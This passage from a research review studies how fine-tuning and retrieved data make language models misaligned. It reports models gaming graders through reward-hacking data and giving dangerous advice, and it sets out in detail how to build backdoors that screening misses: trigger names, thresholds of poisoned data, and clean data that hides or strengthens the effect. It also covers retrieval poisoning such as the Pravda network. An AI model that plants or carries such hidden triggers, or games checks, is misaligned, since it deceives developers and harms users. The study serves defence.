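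Kowal and colleagues tested attribution on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its score for "evil" answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples for which the model's internal activity pointed least towards an "evil" direction, the instruction-following score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8. Some of this reduction may come simply from training on less data. This quick method sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to mathematics problems, where slower gradient-based attribution scores still worked.

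Attribution doesn't always help. Epifano reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% or 25% of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data that attribution ranked highest for each of seven behaviours, and for six of them this worked no better than random removal. Lee and colleagues suspect that the data had drawn out behaviours the model already had, in which case many different examples could have the same effect. Attribution would be most valuable for finding harmful data that looks innocent, such as the number sequences of Betley and colleagues. But *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that attribution does not reliably find examples that pass on a trait without any visible sign of it.

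### How openly harmful the data is

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) offers evidence on whether openly harmful data does more damage than data whose harm is hidden. It compares four datasets by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on each, and scores a sample of 200 answers from each dataset for how explicit the harm is.

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misalignment rate |
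|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The least explicit dataset did the least harm, but among the other three, the more explicit datasets did less harm. Explicitness alone therefore can't be used to rank datasets by harm. It could still have an effect, because the comparison had only one training run per dataset and model, and the four datasets differ in many other ways.

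The ranking by subject of advice isn't stable either. Medical advice did more damage than financial advice here, but Epifano found the opposite with the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, and so did Minder and colleagues. The fine-tuning method may be one reason for the difference.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and very common method, freezes the original weights and learns a restricted change to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

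W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank. Full fine-tuning can adjust d² numbers, but LoRA only 2dr. For d = 5,120 and r = 32, that is about 26 million against 328,000, or 1.25%.

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure programs with both methods. The misalignment rate was 3.4% with LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Four further runs with each method confirmed the contrast. In a separate series with one run per rank, misalignment fell steadily as the rank rose:

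| LoRA rank | Misalignment rate | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which could have hidden some misalignment. But the misalignment rate also fell as rank increased when only coherent prose answers were counted, from 15.8% to 3.1%. Training for longer or at other learning rates did not make full fine-tuning on insecure code much more harmful. Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general, however, since it produced the 21.7% rate for medical advice.

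The proposed explanation for this combines distance and capacity. Distance is how far the most natural way of learning a dataset is from broadly malicious behaviour, and capacity is how freely the training method can change the model. Insecure code is distant, so with enough capacity the model learns a separate skill of writing it, but with little capacity it is easier to lower the loss by strengthening the malicious persona the model already has. Bad medical advice is close, so learning it makes the model broadly misaligned whatever the training method.

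If the account is right, medical advice should cause misalignment under LoRA too. Drake and Eberstadt did not test this, but Epifano's results support it. Other evidence fits less well. Insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, even though they have less capacity. Full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, and the only suggested explanation is that the code lies closer to malicious behaviour in that model. Without an independent measure of that distance, such exceptions are too easy to explain away.

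Their best substitute for distance is how much the training loss changes when they push the model's internal activity along the persona direction. After full fine-tuning, the change was 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine. The misalignment rates rank the datasets in the same order. But they measured the change in models they had already fine-tuned, so it doesn't yet predict a dataset's effect before training.

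In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions from the data before training. Their benchmark tests predictions of whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase one of 16 failures, such as deception or flattery. Leading AI models that read 100 examples did little better than chance. The best ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

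A more structured method reached 80%. A model inspected the dataset and rated how consistently it encouraged each failure, and a simple formula combined the ratings with how common the failure was and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The formula relied mostly on the dataset's highest rating for any failure, even when predicting a different one. How strongly the data encouraged some kind of bad behaviour therefore predicted a failure better than whether the data was about that failure. When the team used the ratings to filter real chat data, the models usually did better on multiple-choice tests but showed little sign of improvement in open conversation.

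## Clean data that hides or strengthens harmful data

Filters usually check training examples one at a time, but the effect of a harmful example also depends on the clean data around it. Adding clean data can limit a model's misbehaviour to certain prompts, where ordinary tests miss it. In some experiments, harmful examples had almost no effect on their own but produced a backdoor once researchers added clean examples.

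### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data and always contained a poisonous ingredient, while all other dishes were safe. None of the models gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. When the team reworded the questions to mention fish or the sea, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of poisonous recipes. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

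The team also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate was far higher when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) required the model to write its answer as a Python string: 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

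GPT-4o's rate on these code-like prompts therefore hardly depended on the share of insecure code. Ordinary chat may do too little to counteract the insecure code here, because it contains no good examples in the same format. The weak dependence also means that the mixture thresholds Wang and colleagues measured on ordinary questions may be too high for prompts that resemble the training data.

Clean data worked better when it came after the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code, then on 10,000 chat examples. The misalignment rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, so a developer could easily miss them.

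### Inoculation prompting

Developers can't always find and remove bad training examples, but inoculation prompting can reduce the harm from training on them. The developer adds an instruction to the examples that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. This should work for the same reason as the teaching control, in which users asked for insecure code to use in a class. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic uses the method to train Claude and has reported that it cuts emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

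A training instruction that asks for harmful behaviour can become a trigger for it. Dubiński's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Including the prompt in training reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but harmless system prompts could bring it back, including one that described the model as a maximally truth-seeking AI. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

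A second test used 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When the team asked the resulting model its name in the format of the 90 answers, it identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. The team then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that prompt at test time, seven of ten models identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters set off the behaviour in some of them. When the training used a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

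Inoculation prompting seems safer when a model trains on its own answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, its misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 11.6% if it had written the answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. For DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and keeps the reasoning, which may partly explain its better results. However, Anthropic's main tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they would not show whether the prompt had become a trigger.

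GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on the teaching control's dataset had a misalignment rate near zero on the standard questions, but 7.1% when the team worded the questions like classroom requests. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. A legitimate reason for the code prevents most of the harm, but some of the harm in GPT-4.1 appeared only with the classroom wording.

### Triggers without clean data

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether misalignment can be hidden without clean data. Saxena trained three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, only on bad medical advice. Every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The models' misalignment rates were 12.2% to 22.8% when the test questions included that instruction, and at most 1.0% when they didn't. Rewording the instruction roughly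 halved the effect in the one model Saxena tested, so that model had learned more than an exact phrase.

Adding clean medical advice made little difference to any of these rates. But the dataset had only 423 clean examples for 1,247 harmful ones, so this comparison does not cover heavy dilution. The models had also already learned to answer ordinary questions well during their post-training as assistants. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger can hide misalignment even when the fine-tuning data contains no clean examples, but earlier clean training may still matter.

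A trigger alone is also less reliable for other subjects. With risky financial advice, Saxena's models still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the tags. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Adding an inoculation prompt during training lowered the model's misalignment rate when tested without the prompt from 54.0% to 11.3%, but at a higher learning rate the prompt gave no clear protection. Adding 30,000 clean examples at this higher rate hid the misalignment much more dependably. It fell to about the level of the original model without the trigger, but stayed between 39% and 54% with it.

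### Subliminal learning

In these experiments, clean data mainly restricted where existing misalignment appeared. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can create a backdoor that harmful examples alone do not. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's text, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. In the standard example, from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a student comes to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls. Misalignment can spread from teacher to student in the same way.

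The student and teacher have to start from the same weights. A plausible explanation is that making the teacher prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights shift in a way that makes it prefer owls too. In a model with different weights, the same pattern of numbers would have no particular connection to owls.

Data other than numbers can also pass a teacher model's preferences to its students. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences spread through all eight new kinds of training task it tested, but unevenly: in summarisation, a preference for whales spread almost every time and a preference for giraffes not at all. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained students on a teacher's paraphrases of existing text. This raised the students'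 preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. Checking such text for harmful content would therefore not reveal what a model would learn from it.

The fine-tuning method may affect how long the trait lasts. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), but Clarke and colleagues also produced it with full fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4b. The trait later vanished in six of the nine full fine-tuning runs but persisted in all nine comparable LoRA runs. The learning rates also differed, so the method may not be the only reason.

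### German answers from number lists

Clarke's team told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. They kept only plain lists of whole numbers and excluded numbers with strong associations, such as 666. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on these lists ten times over and asked it everyday questions, which it never answered in German.

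The team then added lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. Adding 100,000 of these clean lists cut the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%. The student trained on this mix answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training does not explain this. When the student trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the full mixture, it still never answered in German. When it trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German.

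The team also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the proportion that were poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% when no lists were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and returned to 0% when all were. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked when 35% of lists were poisoned and was only 36.7% when 30% were, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Clean data could not make up for having too few poisoned lists. The next table shows results with 100,000 clean lists.

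| Poisoned lists | German answers to "Michael" |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

The minimum of about 500 poisoned lists applies to this model and to batches of 128 examples. Gemma needed a few thousand. Near the minimum, too much clean data also weakened the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%, because most batches then contained no poisoned list. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant, but here clean data first made the backdoor possible and then, in large amounts, diluted it.

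The number of times the student trained on poisoned lists mattered more than how many different poisoned lists there were. The total was 50,000 whether the student trained ten times on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists or once on 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists. The rates were similar, at 72% and 77% in two sets of runs with repeated lists and 84% with new ones.

### Misalignment and other traits

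The result was more worrying with a misaligned teacher. Clarke and colleagues trained a teacher to be misaligned only when the user was Michael, then had it write number lists. A student trained on 100,000 lists written for Michael gave him misaligned answers 6.4% of the time. The rate was 70% when only 4,743 of the 100,000 lists were written for Michael and the rest were clean.

Clean data can also strengthen harmful data without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 answers with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. When the prompt contained the trigger name, adding 20,000 answers with current names raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. These figures are probably too high, because the judge model was lenient. When a person checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona,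 only about 56% showed a coherent one.

The team then tested reward hacking. The poisoned examples were harmless tasks with answers that exploited the grading rule. For example, when the user promised to reward keywords, the answer was a definition made up only of keywords. Each example included an inoculation prompt. After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

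When the team replaced 776 of the reward-hacking examples with the model's own normal answers to other tasks, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt more than doubled, to 15.7%, even though the count, proportion and exposure of reward-hacking examples had all fallen by four-fifths. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate was still only 4.5%. The answers were also far worse than anything in the training data. One wrongly assured a worried relative that a child who had swallowed a button battery would be fine. The team reported the worst of five checkpoints from each run, which inflates the rates, but by only about one percentage point in a model trained on only clean data.

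In an experiment with a small image classifier, clean data both hid and strengthened the effect of poisoned data. The poisoned images were 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The resulting classifier labelled most images of 0 to 4 as 7, even without a patch, but did the same to only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch removed the errors on unpatched digits, but raised the error rate on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 to 60.5%. The added images had trained the classifier to associate the label 7 with the patch instead of the digit.

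### Which clean data strengthens the effect

Clean data strengthened the backdoor most when it closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked the trigger and the trait. In the reward-hacking experiment, the team kept poisoned examples at 20% of the data and varied the source of the other 80%.

| Clean data | Misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |
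| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematics word problems | 6.0% |

The difference was larger with German number lists. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced German answers to 0%. Replacing half lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. So unrelated clean data weakens the backdoor but does not remove it while some closely matched clean data remains.

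The effect also required the trigger. When the team removed all names from the number prompts, the share of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke's team offers a simple statistical explanation. A prompt has two features: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. In the poisoned data they always appear together, so either could account for the trait. Linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the model, because the task is much more prominent than the name. Everyday questions do not involve that task, so the student does not show the trait when it answers them. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

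The team expresses this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. The result is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

*L* is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student is expected to show on everyday prompts with the trigger. *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent the penalties as equivalent numbers of extra examples without the trait, where *a* counts examples with the task and *c* counts examples with the trigger. *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task is more prominent than the trigger.

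For illustration, the team sets a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/50) = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, so that q = 1,

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 1,500/100,050) = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76.

Clean data shrinks the last term, which is large when the task could still explain the trait. Extra poisoned data shrinks only the middle term, so 100,000 poisoned examples alone would still give an L of about 0.03. Unrelated clean data has a q of 0, so it leaves the last term at 30. With 400 poisoned examples, the formula implies that no amount of clean data can raise L above 1 / (1 + 3.75), or 0.21, which may be too low for the trait to show in the model's answers.

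The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% means little, because L is not a rate of German answers and the team chose the constants for illustration. Measurements inside Qwen3-8B are better evidence. The team found the direction in which an instruction to answer in German shifts the model's internal activity. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, activity moved slightly in this direction whether or not the prompt contained the name Michael. In a student trained on the mixture, activity moved about six times as far when the prompt contained Michael and hardly at all when it contained other names.

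Some results do not fit the formula. With q = 1 and a fixed dataset size, it puts the peak at 50% poisoned examples, but the German experiment peaked at 30% to 35%. For a peak at 30%, q would have to be about 0.18, which seems low for clean lists that involved the same task. The formula also implies that poisoned data alone never works, yet Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

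More data of both kinds should also raise L. But in the experiment with the misaligned teacher, 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean lists produced a rate of only 26%, compared with 70% for the much smaller mixture. The formula leaves out batch size and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and both affected the results. Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimiser.

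### Screening data in isolation

A developer who tested the German number lists or the reward-hacking examples alone would have found little or no effect. Deliberate searches can also find harmful data that looks harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI model could write training data that passed a safety screen and still misaligned a small model.

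Clarke and colleagues suggest that the strengthening effect could arise by accident when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models had an unwanted trait, the subject it specialises in could act as the trigger, and the other models' outputs could act as the clean data. The model trained on all these outputs might then show the trait only on that subject.

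No experiment has yet shown this effect in a real training pipeline. The language experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* used purpose-built data and two models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They covered only fine-tuning, almost always with LoRA. The effect did not appear with risky financial advice, which caused substantial misalignment without any clean data. The paper proposes removing templates and tags that identify the source of each example before mixing datasets, but does not test this.

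## Harmful documents in retrieval

A model trained on no harmful text can still receive some in the documents it fetches while answering a question. In a typical system, a search program compares the question with every document in a collection and passes the few best matches to the model. A harmful document has no effect unless the search selects it, but it may then be one of only five that the model reads.

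### Unsafe answers with safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes models less safe when nobody has tampered with the document collection. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without documents. The collection was English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million paragraphs. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best-matching paragraphs, and they told the model to answer only from those. A classifier then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

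Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly by giving far more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B refuses almost every harmful question on its own, but with documents its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

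Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, such as accounts of how famous computer viruses worked. Two models checked the retrieved paragraphs for harmful answers, and a set of five paragraphs counted as harmful only if both models agreed. Just 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer. The table shows how often several of the tested models gave unsafe answers in each situation.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents |
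|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents were associated with much higher rates of harmful responses in every model, but safe documents also raised the rate in most of them. Gemma looks like an exception because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the text it was given.

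### Base rates

Llama-3-8B was four times as likely to give an unsafe answer with harmful documents as with safe ones. It would be easy to conclude that harmful documents caused most of its unsafe answers, but 81.8% of those answers came with safe documents. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common each situation was to begin with. Safe sets were about 18 times as common as harmful ones, which outweighed the fourfold difference in risk:

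| Retrieved documents | Questions | Chance of an unsafe answer | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,296 | 7.9% | 418 |
| Harmful | 296 | 31.5% | 93 |

A type of document can be very dangerous when it appears but still explain little of the total harm if it rarely appears. A perfect filter that replaced every harmful set of documents with a safe one would have lowered the overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. Harmful documents would account for half of the unsafe answers only if they turned up in about 20% of searches.

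The fourfold figure probably does not isolate the effect of harmful documents. Most of the harmful sets were retrieved for questions about malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was already least safe without any documents. The share of unsafe answers attributed to safe documents could also be too high, because a paragraph counted as safe unless both checking models flagged it as harmful.

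An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers the model gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as using a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The team suspects that the model's usual caution doesn't apply because a request to summarise sources is too different from the direct questions in safety training.

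The number of documents also mattered. A single document considerably changed a model's behaviour, and adding more made unsafe answers even more likely, although nearly all the documents were safe. The team did not measure safety with irrelevant documents, so the effect could have come from the subject of the documents, the length of the input or the new instruction.

### Harmful content and input length

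*RAG-Safety-Bench* distinguishes between some of these explanations. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote 346 harmful questions, each based on a Wikipedia article that contains at least part of the answer. They gave five open models that article, other articles on the same topic, unrelated articles on subjects such as gardening and birds, or no articles. They supplied the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the results. The table shows how often each model's answers included the specific harmful information in the article.

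| Model | No documents | Unrelated | On topic | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

These figures measure accuracy, but a correct answer about a historical crime may be harmless. Three safety classifiers therefore also checked the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy rates but followed a similar pattern. All five models gave harmful answers most often with the exact article and least often with unrelated ones. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as with no documents, or less often, while Phi gave them slightly more often and Qwen clearly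 more often.

The results favour harmful content over length as the main explanation. The exact-answer condition used only one document, while the other two nearly always used two or three, so the models did worst with the fewest documents. Part of the jump in accuracy comes from new knowledge, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models could answer questions once given an abstract. On a separate set of harmless questions, the same five models were right at most 10% of the time without documents and 82% to 92% of the time with the right one. Llama and Phi gave the harmful answer in only about 41% of cases even when the document contained it, so some of their caution remained.

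The low rates are weaker evidence against an effect of length than they appear. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer only from the documents, and unrelated documents did not contain an answer. Without documents, Phi-4 rejected a question about a method for causing fatal car accidents as inappropriate. Given articles about gardening, it replied only that they did not mention the subject. Such a refusal is little evidence of whether the longer input had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

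Qwen's results support An and colleagues' account, in which safe documents draw out a model's dangerous knowledge. Without documents, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. Given related articles, it wrote that they did not contain the answer and then listed steps anyway. The other models mostly did not behave this way, whereas safe documents increased unsafe answers in most of the models that An and colleagues tested. The two studies tested different models and defined safe documents differently. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as safe unless both checking models flagged it, so some of their safe paragraphs may have contained useful facts in an innocent form. The newer benchmark left out any on-topic article that even partly answered the question.

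Base rates also help reconcile the two results. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 66% with the exact article and 12% with on-topic ones. If a search found the exact answer for 5.3% of harmful questions and related text for the rest, about three-quarters of the accurate answers would come without the exact article. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different sets of questions, but it shows that the exact answer can be by far the most dangerous document and still account for a minority of accurate answers in ordinary use.

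### Harmful examples in the input

A model's input can also contain examples of an assistant behaving badly, such as sample answers or a saved conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues showed that such examples can cause emergent misalignment without fine-tuning. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's team sees this as a conflict between being safe and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

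Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2 to 64 and found that more examples did not produce more misalignment. The table gives misalignment rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding incoherent answers.

| Number of examples | Risky financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
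| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Two examples of bad financial advice had at least as strong an effect as any larger number, and the effect weakened from 16 examples, as Gemini refused more often. Examples of false beliefs had little effect until there were about four. The team used only one set of examples for each subject, so the decline could also be due to the particular examples added or the length of the input. When the team presented the same texts as documents to consult, the rate was zero at almost every dose and never above 1.6%.

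Gemini's answers depended far more on what the team asked it to do with the text than on the number of examples. When the team presented eight pieces of bad financial advice as documents, none of the answers were misaligned. When they added a request to continue in the same style and attitude, 68% were. The same request did no harm when the documents contained sensible advice, so the effect required both harmful content and a request to imitate it. Labelling the bad advice as examples of what not to do kept the rate of misaligned answers at zero. Instructing the model in the system prompt to treat the text as untrusted evidence cut the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero in four separate tests.

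Liu and colleagues then tried a real search over a collection in which half of the documents were harmful. The search returned eight documents per question. On average, 26% of those returned for finance questions and 46% of those returned for sports questions were harmful. Gemini still gave little harmful advice when the team presented the documents as evidence. Only 1.0% of its answers to finance questions and 2.6% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the team asked it to follow the documents' behaviour, these rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

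This result differs from that of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark, where one harmful document did so much damage, but they asked for dangerous information, which the document supplied. Liu and colleagues asked ordinary questions about money and sport, which a careful model could answer well while disregarding the bad advice.

The effect of examples also depends on the model. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either format. The balance of harmful and harmless examples can matter as well as their number. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) found that adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made two models less likely to comply with harmful requests. It made a third slightly more likely to comply and had no clear effect on a fourth.

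Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared placing examples in the input with fine-tuning on the same medical data. Kaplan placed 100 medical exchanges before each question, written as though Qwen3.5-9B had given the answers itself. Even when all 100 answers were harmful, none of the model's 194 answers to new medical questions contained harmful advice. Its tendency to turn down extra resources or power was within one percentage point of the level with correct examples. Fine-tuning on 6,000 harmful answers lowered that tendency by 12 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on correct ones.

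The harmful examples did have some effect on the model's reasoning. The model left 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, while it answered all of them after correct examples. On 75% of the questions about its behaviour, its reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 39% after correct examples.

Kaplan ran this test only with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, which may have hidden a change. A version fine-tuned on 75% harmful data also looked normal with reasoning on, but was 30 points worse with it off. The test also compared reading 100 examples with training on 6,000, so it doesn't show that training on an example has more effect than reading it.

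### The Pravda network

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker can determine the answer to a chosen question by planting a few texts, even in a very large collection. The collection's size offers little protection because the planted texts only have to outrank the other documents on that one subject.

Anyone can add documents to the live web. The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots this way is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites unconnected to the newspaper of that name. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them; one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspect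 that the real audience is AI models, and call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. They tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was distorting what chatbots tell people about the news by flooding search results and web crawlers.

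NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a figure of 24% for Pravda claims. The nine-point drop from the earlier figure does not measure the size of any improvement, because the May figure also counts replies in which a chatbot failed to answer.

### Volume and data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. A data void is a subject on which a search finds few reliable sources. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may cite a propaganda site because it finds little else, whether or not anyone set out to manipulate the chatbot.

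On 22 April 2025, the team asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 replies. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Another three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and the other five covered detailed claims that appeared only on Pravda sites.

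| Questions | Example | Replies | Replies citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's | Did Azov fighters burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Well-known claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

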